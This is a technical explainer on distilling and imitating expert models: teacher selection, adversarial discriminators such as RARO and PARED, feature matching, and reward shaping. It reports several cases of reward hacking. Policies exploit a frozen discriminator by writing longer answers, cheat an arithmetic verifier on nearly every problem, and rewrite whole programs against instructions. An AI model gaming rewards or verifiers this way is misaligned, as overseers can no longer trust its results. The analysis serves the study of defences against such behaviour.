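With the dissimilar teacher, TIDE raised the student's accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3%. Answers became about a third as long, and the share without a final answer in the required format fell from 66% to 5%. With the similar teacher, accuracy rose by only one percentage point. A simpler experiment supports ignoring agreement. Training the student only on the 60% of positions where it best matched the teacher gave 7.2% accuracy, while training on the 20% where they differed most gave 14.6%.

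Measuring accuracy alone can miss the problem. When Yu and colleagues gave the second correction a quarter of its normal weight, accuracy stayed at about 20%, but the answers became nearly four times as long and formatting errors rose from 706 to 5,510. Checking the length of answers and counting repeated passages is easy and would have revealed this at once. TIDE also relies on the teacher's predictions being sound, and the researchers tested it only on mathematics.

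### Teachers that favour wrong answers

A teacher can also mislead a student whose answers are readable. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had students write 16 answers per question and compared the right and wrong answers to each question. They counted how often a wrong answer had a lower reverse KL than a right one, which means that distillation would penalise the wrong answer less.

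| Student and teacher | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 23–27% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 36–39% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | 35–38% | 50% | 66% |

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in many subjects, the Qwen3 teachers' feedback favoured the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the largest teacher did worst. A larger teacher probably has more knowledge, but a small student's way of reasoning can still be unfamiliar to it.

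Zhan and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that teachers prefer wrong answers. The figures may overstate this, because the comparison sums the differences between student and teacher over all the tokens. A short wrong answer can score better than a long correct one simply because it has fewer tokens on which student and teacher can disagree. But standard on-policy distillation sums the differences in the same way, so the student would still receive the misleading feedback.

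Their remedy is to adjust the teacher before it teaches. They train it to maximise

task reward − β × KL(new teacher ‖ old teacher) + η × KL(new teacher ‖ student).

With a negative η, the last term pulls the teacher toward the student's way of writing, while the task reward keeps the teacher's answers correct. Students then learned more from the adjusted teacher than from SFT or ordinary distillation. With a positive η, the teacher kept its own abilities but its students' performance collapsed. A company could train its model this way to stop competitors from copying it.

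The adjustment needs a reward for correct answers, which limits its use. A hospital could adjust a teacher this way if it could check diagnoses automatically, but then it could also reward the student directly. Hospitals that chose distillation because they had no such check could not use the adjustment.

In the same experiments, much of the divergence measured over the whole vocabulary came from common tokens such as "the" and the comma, in places where neither model was likely to write them. Matching these tiny probabilities doesn't help the student reason. TIDE's second correction therefore measures divergence only over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens.

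The usual divergence also varies by task. It was 0.1 to 0.2 nats per token for mathematics and 0.5 to 1.1 for open-ended questions. A divergence of 0.2 nats is therefore ordinary in mathematics but unusually low for open-ended questions, where it might be a reason to check for repetition.

### Copying a teacher's flaws and choosing a better one

The term "teacher hacking" also has an older, broader meaning. Deng and colleagues credit it to Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) and define it as a student overfitting to its teacher's particular flaws. If a teacher model tends to attribute chest pain in young patients to anxiety, a student can move closer to the teacher by learning the same habit. The student can do this without manipulating the context, and its notes may look entirely normal. Divergence from the teacher can't reveal the flaw because the student has copied it accurately. Detecting the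 flaw requires a measure that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as diagnoses confirmed by later tests.

A better choice of teacher can prevent some of these problems, but the most accurate model isn't always the best teacher. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, propose a way to choose a teacher without training a student on each candidate. They collect a small sample of each candidate's answers and compute how each answer would change the student's parameters. A teacher scores well if these changes are small and consistent across answers, and poorly if they are large and in directions the other answers don't share. Computing the score doesn't require a verifier or access to the teacher's probabilities.

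The researchers tested it with 15 teachers on two sets of maths problems. The ranking of teachers by score closely matched how well their students did after training, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Choosing the teacher by this score instead of by accuracy improved student performance by up to 7.4%. These students learned by SFT on the teachers' finished answers, so the score may work less well for on-policy distillation. For that method, a developer can check more directly before training by having the student write some answers and counting how often its most probable next tokens are also the teacher's. Yu and colleagues used this measure to tell their similar pair from their dissimilar one.

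## Rewarding answers that pass for the expert's

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which human experts can't supply and many commercial models don't expose. A developer who has only finished texts can instead use adversarial imitation, which trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's outputs from the policy's and rewards the policy for outputs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator has the same role as Eva in Christiano's proposal, except that no human changes their behaviour to be closer to the model's.

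### The loop and its origin

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the method for simulated robots. They wanted a policy that could learn from recorded behaviour alone, without a reward and without asking the expert for corrections as DAgger does. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator on these records and on the expert's demonstrations, so that it estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert.
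3. Give each of the policy's actions the reward −ln(1 − D), which rises with D, and change the policy by a small step.
4. Start again with the new policy.

The researchers tested adversarial imitation on nine control tasks. The experts were policies that had learned each task from its true reward, so the researchers could measure skill directly. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, plain copying of recorded actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while adversarial imitation equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. But copying needed less data on one easier task, and adversarial imitation needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

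The experiments included two older methods whose scorers could only combine a fixed list of features. On a four-legged robot called Ant, both produced policies that did worse than random movement. Ho and Ermon explain that if the list leaves out whatever accounts for the expert's behaviour, a policy can do well on every listed feature without behaving like the expert.

Researchers have since applied the loop to language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on the written answers of GPT-5-Chat, with a discriminator providing the reward. The student performed comparably to its teacher on an automatic evaluation graded by GPT-4o. Style may also affect such a grader's scores, so the result doesn't establish that the student acquired all of the teacher's competence.

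### The best possible discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of contest between two networks, derives the best discriminator for a fixed policy:

D(y) = expert(y) / ( expert(y) + policy(y) ).

Suppose specialists name a clot in 60% of their notes for one group of patients, and the policy names one in 20%. For a note that names a clot, D is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For any other note it is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. The rewards are 1.39 and 0.41, so training makes the policy name clots more often. If the policy overshoots to 80%, a newly trained discriminator gives the clot notes 0.43 and the others 0.67, so training makes the policy name clots less often.

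The log-probability reward in the previous section had no such correction, so it taught the policy to give only the expert's favourite answer. Adversarial imitation has the correction only while the discriminator keeps learning. If the discriminator were frozen at 0.75 and 0.33, it would keep rewarding clot notes until the policy wrote nothing else.

When the policy reaches 60%, D is ½ for every note. All notes then earn the same reward, 0.69, so only the discriminator's random errors can still push the policy in any direction. The final discriminator is therefore of little use as a grader, even if it guided the policy well earlier in training.

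D can also be ½ because the discriminator is too weak or is given too little information, as would happen if Eva judged notes only by their headings and tone.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln( D / (1 − D) ) = ln expert(y) − ln policy(y).

The right-hand side is the reward that on-policy distillation gets from a teacher, summed over a whole answer. A good discriminator can therefore estimate this reward from samples, without needing the expert's probabilities.

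With Ho and Ermon's reward and an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here is the sum of the KL divergences from the expert and from the policy to an equal mixture of the two. In the example, it is 0.17 nats when the policy names clots 20% of the time and zero at 60%. It cannot exceed 2 × ln 2, or 1.39 nats, whereas forward and reverse KL can be infinite.

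### A critic that compares two answers

Many collections of expert work contain answers without the reasoning behind them. Running SFT on such answers with a model that reasons first would require adding up the answer's probability over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impossible in practice. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this with Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which lets the policy reason freely and judges only the answer.

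They first considered a critic that looks at one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". As the policy approaches the expert, such a critic is reduced to guessing, and the policy's rewards become erratic. RARO's critic instead sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without being told which is which. It reasons about them and then picks one or declares a tie. For mathematics, the rewards are:

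| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that can't tell the answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it does best to choose an answer only when that choice is more than 55% likely to be correct. When it declares a tie, the policy receives 0.6 for an answer as good as the expert's, whereas a guessing critic would give it 0 or 1 at random.

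Several other devices keep the contest stable:

- One language model plays both roles under different prompts. This saves memory, and each update trains both roles at once. On the harder mathematics task, the critic's part counted for eight-ninths of the training objective.
- Half of the pairs used to train the critic come from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's earlier answers. Without the buffer, the policy went back to old tricks after the critic had forgotten them. The critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and in the end it declared a tie every time.
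- Training leaves out answers and verdicts that run too long, and ignores any attempt for which the critic's verdict is unreadable.
- A small KL penalty, with β = 0.001, holds the model near its starting point.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. The third task is writing poems to a prompt, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5, as the judge, preferred the model's poem to the published one.

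| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward for the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier reward | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | none available |

At 7 billion parameters, training with RARO raised the DeepMath score by 13 points over the untrained model, compared with 22 points for training with the verifier and no gain for SFT. On Countdown, RARO needed more training steps than the verifier method to reach a similar level. Each RARO step also took 15% to 32% longer on the two mathematical tasks.

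On Countdown, the model trained with RARO learned to search by trying combinations, noting whether each result was too high or too low, and continuing until it found 24. The SFT model did not search. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the RARO model's accuracy from 33% to 61%, while the SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7%. Copying only the style of GPT-5, which wrote the Countdown demonstrations, would not have produced this improvement.

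### How able the critic must be

The DeepMath result is good evidence that a critic can reward substance, but the task offered hardly anything else to reward. The critic was given only the final answers, such as "π" and "−8π/2", and was prompted to identify the correct one. The policy had no headings or tone to copy, so it could pass for the expert only by getting the answer right. The expert's answer was the known correct one, which the verifier also used. The nine-point gap between RARO and the verifier at 7B is therefore roughly the loss from replacing a reliable comparison with a learned one.

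Even on such bare answers, the critic had to be able to reason. Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter system:

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The critic that didn't reason eventually called every pair a tie, so the policy received a reward of 0.6 whatever it wrote and had nothing to learn from. Its final accuracy was about the same as after SFT.

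A simplified calculation shows how the reward for being right depends on the critic's ability. Suppose the critic can work out the right answer to a share c of the problems and declares a tie on the rest. A correct answer from the policy always earns 0.6. A wrong one earns 0 if the critic works out the problem and 0.6 if it doesn't, which averages 0.6 × (1 − c). The advantage of being right is therefore 0.6 × c, which is 0.3 when c = 0.5 and zero when c = 0. On Countdown, a weak critic can have a high c because checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic. On DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch, so the critic needs to be about as good at mathematics as the policy.

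The real critic probably missed many errors. After 150 steps, it labelled about 70% of pairs as ties, but the finished 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Unless the policy was far more accurate in training, many of those ties included a wrong answer.

A further experiment tested whether the critic could judge quality as well as recognise the expert. Cai and colleagues had the policy write several answers to each problem, and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament. Because the policy wrote all the answers, the critic couldn't choose between them by recognising the policy's habits. With 16 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 58% to 68%. The same kind of tournament raised accuracy on Countdown from 54% to 75%. In poetry, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate stayed at 25%. Training with the critic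 had made the model's poems much better, as judged by GPT-5, but the critic couldn't pick out the poems that GPT-5 would prefer.

Poetry training was also less stable, with the rewards of both policy and critic fluctuating. For poetry, the critic earned 0.5 for a tie, no more than it could earn by guessing, which may have weakened the stabilising effect of ties. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the fluctuation could reflect real differences of taste, since many styles of poem can be equally good.

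Clinical notes lie somewhere between these tasks. A critic that sees only the transcript, the diagnosis and the recommended test is in much the same position as the DeepMath critic. If it can reason from a swollen calf and a long flight to a clot, it will reject "muscle strain". A critic that sees whole notes has easier ways to earn its reward. If specialists write "SOB" for shortness of breath and the policy writes it out, the critic can identify the specialist's note without considering the patient.

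Adversarial training might still improve the policy's diagnoses eventually. Once the policy learns to use the expert's abbreviation, the critic needs another way to tell their answers apart. When all the differences in manner are gone, only differences in substance remain. But nothing guarantees that this happens before training ends. A critic that can't judge diagnoses will also stop telling the answers apart once their manner matches, and the average reward will look the same as if the policy had become an expert. As *Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes, the discriminator replaces the verifier entirely in methods of this kind, so no other reward can correct it.

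*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains a judge and a policy together from experts' answers without their reasoning. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to an answer being the reference one. This graded reward could in principle separate answers that RARO's critic would label as ties, but it is still limited to differences the judge can detect.

### A discriminator with eight named features

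RARO's critic writes out reasons for its verdicts, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable account of what it rewards, and its preferences can change greatly during training. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator to a few properties that people can name and inspect. Their method is called PARED, and its feature map reduces each answer to eight numbers:

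- a score for helpfulness and a score for harmlessness, both from a 27-billion-parameter language model
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical program infers from the words in the answer
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression,

D = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−s) ),

where s is a weighted sum of the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, plus a constant. The policy's reward is ln D, and a KL penalty holds it near its starting point. During training, a program keeps refitting the 44 weights to the policy's recent answers.

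Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than human experts wrote the 4,000 demonstrations for the main experiments. It was instructed to answer as an expert would, either for adults or for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, and a single 3-billion-parameter policy learned to answer both audiences.

The short list of features limits what the policy can learn. Once the policy's averages for the 44 terms match the expert's, the best discriminator of this form does no better than chance, however much the answers differ in other ways. Two clinical notes of equal length, one naming a clot and one a strained muscle, could easily have nearly the same topic shares. Only the helpfulness score could separate them, and only if the model that assigns it gives the wrong one a lower score. Most of PARED's information about competence therefore comes from that model. A hospital using the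 method would need to add features, such as whether the note includes an order for the test indicated by the findings.

Wiliński and colleagues also examined how much the discriminator's success depended on expertise. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random expert answer scores higher than a random policy answer, where 0.5 is chance. The discriminator reached 0.875 when separating GPT-5.1's expert answers from GPT-OSS-20B's answers. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the expert instructions and one without, AUC was only 0.676. Much of the discriminator's success probably came from detecting which model had written an answer rather than the expert behaviour the instructions asked for.

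Choosing among one model's answers was harder still. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 candidates for each prompt and picked the one with the highest D. A judge preferred that candidate to a random other one in 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The candidates were often similar, which left little to choose between.

### The length shortcut

Two PARED runs, one with the discriminator frozen after its first fit and one with refitting, started from a model already trained with SFT on the demonstrations. In the frozen run, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator's AUC fell to 0.076, meaning it rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92% of pairs.

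The weights show how this happened. For the adult audience, length had a weight of +2.57 and its square a weight of +2.75. An increase from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the normalised length from 0.28 to 0.72. Leaving aside the products with other features, the score s goes up by

2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) ≈ 2.4.

This multiplies the odds that the answer is the expert's by about 10, which would raise a D of 0.5 to above 0.9 without any change in the answer's other features.

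Both runs began from the same model, whose answers were already almost indistinguishable from the expert's on these features (AUC was only 0.52 at the start of the refitted run). The first discriminator therefore had little difference to learn from. A slight tendency in the data was enough to give length a positive weight, and the formula applied that weight even to answers far longer than typical demonstrations. The policy then exploited this, as expected from the two-diagnosis example with a frozen discriminator.

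With refitting, long answers counted against the policy. Average length ended at 648 tokens and AUC near 0.54. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with those the original model gave before any of this training. It judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its two verdicts disagreed. SFT alone had a win rate of 79.0%.

| Starting point | Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
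|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| SFT model | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Training with a frozen discriminator and all eight features undid much of the benefit of SFT. Removing length from the features prevented most of the damage without any refitting. It also seems to have helped the policy that started from the original model even more than refitting did. The margins of error are about three to four points, and comparisons between the evaluations with and without length are less certain because they were run separately. A developer who can identify a shortcut beforehand may do best to remove the feature that allows it, while refitting is useful against shortcuts that nobody has identified.

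Refitting the discriminator requires choosing which policy answers to train it on. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends explicitly on this choice, and uses persistent comparisons to make the reward more stable. A discriminator trained only on the earliest answers can't respond to new tricks, as in the frozen run, while one trained only on the latest forgets old tricks, as RARO's critic did without its replay buffer. RARO and PARED use similar compromises. RARO takes half of the critic's pairs from the policy's history, and PARED splits the total weight equally between the initial data and answers from the last 30 steps.

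The 85.8% is harder to interpret than the length figures. In the refitted run from the SFT model, the judge's assessment of the answers improved even though the overall distance between the policy's features and the expert's roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on the researchers' measure. Closer resemblance on the eight features therefore can't explain the gain. The answers also became somewhat longer, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour length or a certain style.

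It is also unclear whether PARED's learned weights are better than rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Starting from the SFT model, that simpler reward had a win rate of 73.8%, well below PARED. But when the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, the simpler reward reached 75.9% and PARED 61.8%. PARED may be most useful where expert examples are scarce. With only 500 demonstrations, it had a win rate of about 65% for the main model, compared with 58% for SFT alone.

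### Matching features without a discriminator

A policy can also learn to match an expert's features without a discriminator. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, call their version energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). The feature map is a frozen copy of the model from before training. When this copy reads a text, it produces thousands of internal numbers, and the method takes those from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. Training then works as follows:

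1. Take a passage from a demonstration and have the policy write several continuations.
2. Compute the features of each continuation and of the expert's own continuation.
3. Reward each continuation with

2 × (similarity to the expert's continuation) − 2 × (average similarity to the policy's other continuations).

Similarity here means multiplying the two lists of features number by number and adding the results. The subtraction keeps the policy from writing only the expert's most common continuation. Suppose the only feature is which of two diagnoses a note names. The average reward for a diagnosis is twice the difference between the expert's probability of naming it and the policy's. If specialists name a clot 60% of the time and the policy does so 20% of the time, the reward for a clot is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.8, and the reward for the other diagnosis is −0.8. Both rewards are zero when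 the policy reaches 60%, and above that the reward for a clot is negative. The method computes this correction directly from the policy's samples, so it has no discriminator to refit.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with solutions, and separately on raw code without instructions. The scores below come from each method's best runs on benchmark problems, where a program must pass unit tests to count as correct. The last column measures how badly the model predicts held-out solutions, in nats per token.

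| Training | Solved, first data set | Solved in 16 tries, first data set | Solved, raw code | Prediction loss, first data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 47.3% | 0.34 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 50.4% | 0.29 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 54.8% | 0.21 |
| Unit tests as the reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | not possible | 0.77 |

EBFT did about as well as training on unit tests, although it never ran a program. This is clear evidence that rewarding resemblance can improve competence, since a program either passes its tests or fails. The model trained on unit tests became much worse at predicting the expert's solutions. Its loss of 0.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 46% per token, against 81% for EBFT. EBFT can include an SFT term in its objective, but it predicted the expert's solutions better than SFT even with feature matching alone.

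EBFT's features did not need to come from a very capable model. Computing them with a 7-billion-parameter network brought no improvement, and even a network with random weights did only modestly worse. In RARO, by contrast, a critic that couldn't reason was useless. The difference is probably that RARO's critic must identify which of two unlabelled answers is the expert's, whereas EBFT is given the expert's continuation and only has to measure how far the policy's continuations are from it.

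Jelassi and colleagues prove that a policy can't succeed through superficial imitation if the features are rich enough that matching their averages means matching the whole distribution. They suppose, but have not shown, that their thousands of features come close to this. Whitening, which rescales the features so that a few large ones don't dominate, was one of the choices that mattered most. It would probably matter for clinical notes too, where a wrong diagnosis might change only a few small features.

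EBFT also removes the length shortcut, because every contination has the same length as the expert's. The continuations used in training were only eight tokens long, though the improvement in feature matching carried over to longer texts. Short continuations could be useful to a hospital, because "pulmonary embolism" makes up a large part of eight tokens but a tiny part of a 500-token note. Good style would therefore be much less likely to make up for a wrong diagnosis. However, each continuation starts from text that a specialist wrote. If the specialist has already recorded the long flight and the swollen calf, the policy isn't trained to identify them as important. EBFT is also slower than SFT, and the researchers have tested it only on code and translation, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

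## Combining resemblance with a reward for success

Developers who can check whether a model's output succeeds usually want to use that check along with examples of expert work. A verifier can confirm that a clinical note names the right diagnosis, while specialists' notes show how to write such a note. But the way developers combine the score for success with the score for resemblance affects what the model learns, and some combinations reward it for cheating or for giving up accuracy to sound like a specialist.

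### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

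Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards of the wrong form, and proved which form is safe. Choose any rule Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential. At every step, add

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the original reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Whatever rule the designer chooses for Φ, the policies that were best before are still best.

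The proof adds up the extra terms over a whole run. With γ = 1 and three steps, the sum is

[Φ₁ − Φ₀] + [Φ₂ − Φ₁] + [Φ₃ − Φ₂] = Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, which is called telescoping. With a smaller γ, the same cancellation over T steps leaves γᵀ × Φ(last) − Φ(first). If the potential of the final situation is zero, only −Φ(first) remains, and the starting situation doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

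For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, the penalty for riding away then equals the reward for riding back, so riding in a circle yields no net reward.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy score highest in some task, except for multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

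For a language model, the situation is the text so far. The potential could be a resemblance score for the unfinished note, which is 0.1 before the model writes anything. Suppose a note that reads like a specialist's scores 0.5 after the history and 0.8 after the assessment, while a clumsy note scores 0.2 and 0.3 at the same points.

| Note | After the history | After the assessment | At the end | Total |
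|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads like a specialist's | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Clumsy | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The deduction at the end cancels whatever the note has gained. If a program instead uses the finished note's resemblance score as the reward, without this deduction, the notes receive different rewards, 0.8 and 0.3. This reward isn't of the safe form and can change which policy is best.

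Suppose the specialist-like note has the wrong diagnosis and the clumsy one has the right diagnosis. If success adds 1 to the reward and resemblance has a weight of 1, the clumsy note scores higher, 1.3 to 0.8. At a weight of 2.5, the specialist-like note scores higher, 2.0 to 1.75, despite its wrong diagnosis. When resemblance is scored from 0 to 1, the weight is the largest drop in success rate that a gain in resemblance can offset. At a weight of 0.2, a policy could raise its total reward while losing up to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

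The safe form adds the same total reward to every answer, so it can't make a model prefer a well-written correct note to a badly written one. GRPO usually compares only the answers' totals, so the added amount cancels out and has no effect. It can speed up learning only in algorithms that use the reward at each step. A developer who wants the expert's manner as well as correct answers has to change the goal, and then the theorem no longer applies.

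### Partial credit from an expert's solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use an expert's solution to help a model learn tasks on which it almost never succeeds:

1. A language model extracts the important intermediate results from one reference solution. The last item on the list is the final answer.
2. The policy writes its own solution, and the program divides it into segments.
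3. After each segment, the program counts how many results on the list the policy has reached.
4. The segment's reward is the increase in the count.

These rewards telescope too, so the total for a solution is its final count. But simple counting could reward a failed attempt more than a successful one. If the list has five items, an attempt that reaches the first four and then fails scores 4, while an attempt that gets the answer by a different route may score only 1. Fu and colleagues therefore count an item as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it. Reaching the answer by any route then earns all five points.

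They prove that, if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies are the same as under a reward for the answer alone. They note that, unlike potential-based shaping, their method lets failed attempts keep their partial credit. This can change how policies rank when none of those available always succeeds. Suppose one policy solves half the problems and earns no partial credit on the rest, which averages 2.5 points. Another solves 30% and reaches four intermediate results on each of the rest, which averages 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4, or 4.3 points. Training would favour the second policy, although it solves fewer problems.

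The advantage is a much stronger learning signal. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. One of the researchers' simulated tasks took more than 12 million attempts to produce a single success. On extremely hard mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer produced no progress, but rewarding segments improved the success rate when the model had more tokens to reason with.

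The list of results also determines how closely the policy must follow the expert. If the list included every token of the reference solution, training would be close to imitation. If it contained only the answer, the reward would be the same as an ordinary verifier's. A list of intermediate results gives credit for substance, unlike the word overlap that Deng and colleagues measured at each step, but a person or model still has to choose the results well.

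### Adding and multiplying

Many verifiers can be fooled, and a resemblance score may help because experts don't usually cheat. Suppose an honest attempt passes the verifier 20% of the time, and a discriminator scores it 0.6 whether or not it passes. A cheat always passes, but the discriminator scores it only 0.05.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0.20 | 1.00 |
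| Resemblance alone | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Adding the resemblance score to the reward for success lets a solution that cheats keep its full point for passing, however unlike an expert's work it looks, so training rewards cheating. Multiplying the two removes most of that point, because the solution's resemblance score is low.

A larger weight on resemblance could also make the sum favour honesty. In this example, the weight has to exceed 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45. But a weight large enough to prevent the cheat can make resemblance count for more than success. At a weight of 1.5, a failed answer with a resemblance of 0.9 scores 1.35, while a correct answer with a resemblance of 0.2 scores 1.30.

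The product has no weight to choose, but it protects against cheating only under certain conditions. When the cheat always passes, honesty pays if

honest pass rate × honest resemblance > resemblance of the cheat.

If the model's honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, they average 0.03 and the cheat scores higher. The same happens at a 20% pass rate if the discriminator gives the cheat more than 0.12. The model therefore needs some skill, and the discriminator needs to recognise the cheat clearly.

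Multiplying also gives zero to every failed attempt, so it can't help a weak model that nearly always fails. The model needs another way to start learning, such as SFT or partial credit.

The product also does not put success strictly first. A failed answer scores zero, but a policy can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy for more resemblance. For example, a policy that passes 60% of the time with a resemblance of 0.5 averages 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with a resemblance of 0.3 averages 0.27.

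### VARL's gated reward

*Right in the Right Way* tests the product on three tasks with a method called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL):

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and a verifier checks them.
2. A feature map extracts the properties that the discriminator will see.
3. The discriminator estimates the probability D that these features came from a demonstration.
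4. An answer that passes earns D, and one that fails earns 0.
5. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and on policy answers that passed.

The researchers call the reward gated because resemblance counts only after the answer has passed. They also leave failed answers out of the discriminator's training, because it could otherwise learn to recognise obvious failures, which the verifier already catches, instead of learning how the policy's correct answers differ from the expert's.

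Using D itself as the reward avoids two problems. On-policy distillation corresponds to the reward ln(D/(1 − D)), which is negative whenever D is below ½. A correct answer with D = 0.1 would earn −2.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer, so the policy could raise its reward by answering incorrectly. Ho and Ermon's reward, −ln(1 − D), is never negative but has no upper limit. It rises from 4.6 at D = 0.99 to 6.9 at D = 0.999, and large values make training noisy.

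With an ideal discriminator, VARL's average reward is

pass rate × ( ½ − ¼ × Δ ),

where Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the features of the demonstrations and those of the policy's correct answers:

Δ = Σ ( expert(z) − policy(z) )² / ( expert(z) + policy(z) ).

The sum runs over all possible features z. Δ is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap, so a policy can gain at most half its pass rate by matching the expert perfectly.

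Adversarial training is often unstable, so the researchers took several precautions. They trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. After that, half of the policy answers it trained on were recent and half were sampled at random from the whole history. They also paused its training whenever it classified more than 80% of the latest answers correctly, so that it didn't get too far ahead of the policy.

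The table compares VARL's main results with training on the verifier's reward alone.

| Task and measure | Before | After VARL | Verifier reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing: programs that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but it often rewrote the whole program |
| Stories: preferred to a human's story | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories were ominous |
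| Arithmetic: problems really solved | 20% | 60% | Cheated on nearly every problem |

### Fixing bugs without rewriting the program

The bug-fixing data came from programming competitions and contained 22,000 training examples, each with a faulty program, unit tests and a human's correction. People usually change as little as possible when they fix a bug, so the researchers used edit distance, the number of tokens inserted or deleted, to measure the manner of a fix. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and told it in the prompt not to rewrite everything from scratch.

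Training with unit tests alone made the model rewrite whole programs. The reward depended only on whether the program passed the tests, so neither the instruction nor the amount of code changed affected it. A complete rewrite can be correct but unhelpful to a programmer who has to review it. VARL was about as accurate as training with unit tests alone, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of human programmers.

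In one example, the faulty program tried to use the result of a Python command that sorts a list but returns nothing, and it wrote powers with the wrong symbol. The model trained with SFT corrected the symbol but left the sorting error. The model trained on unit tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both errors and changed almost nothing else.

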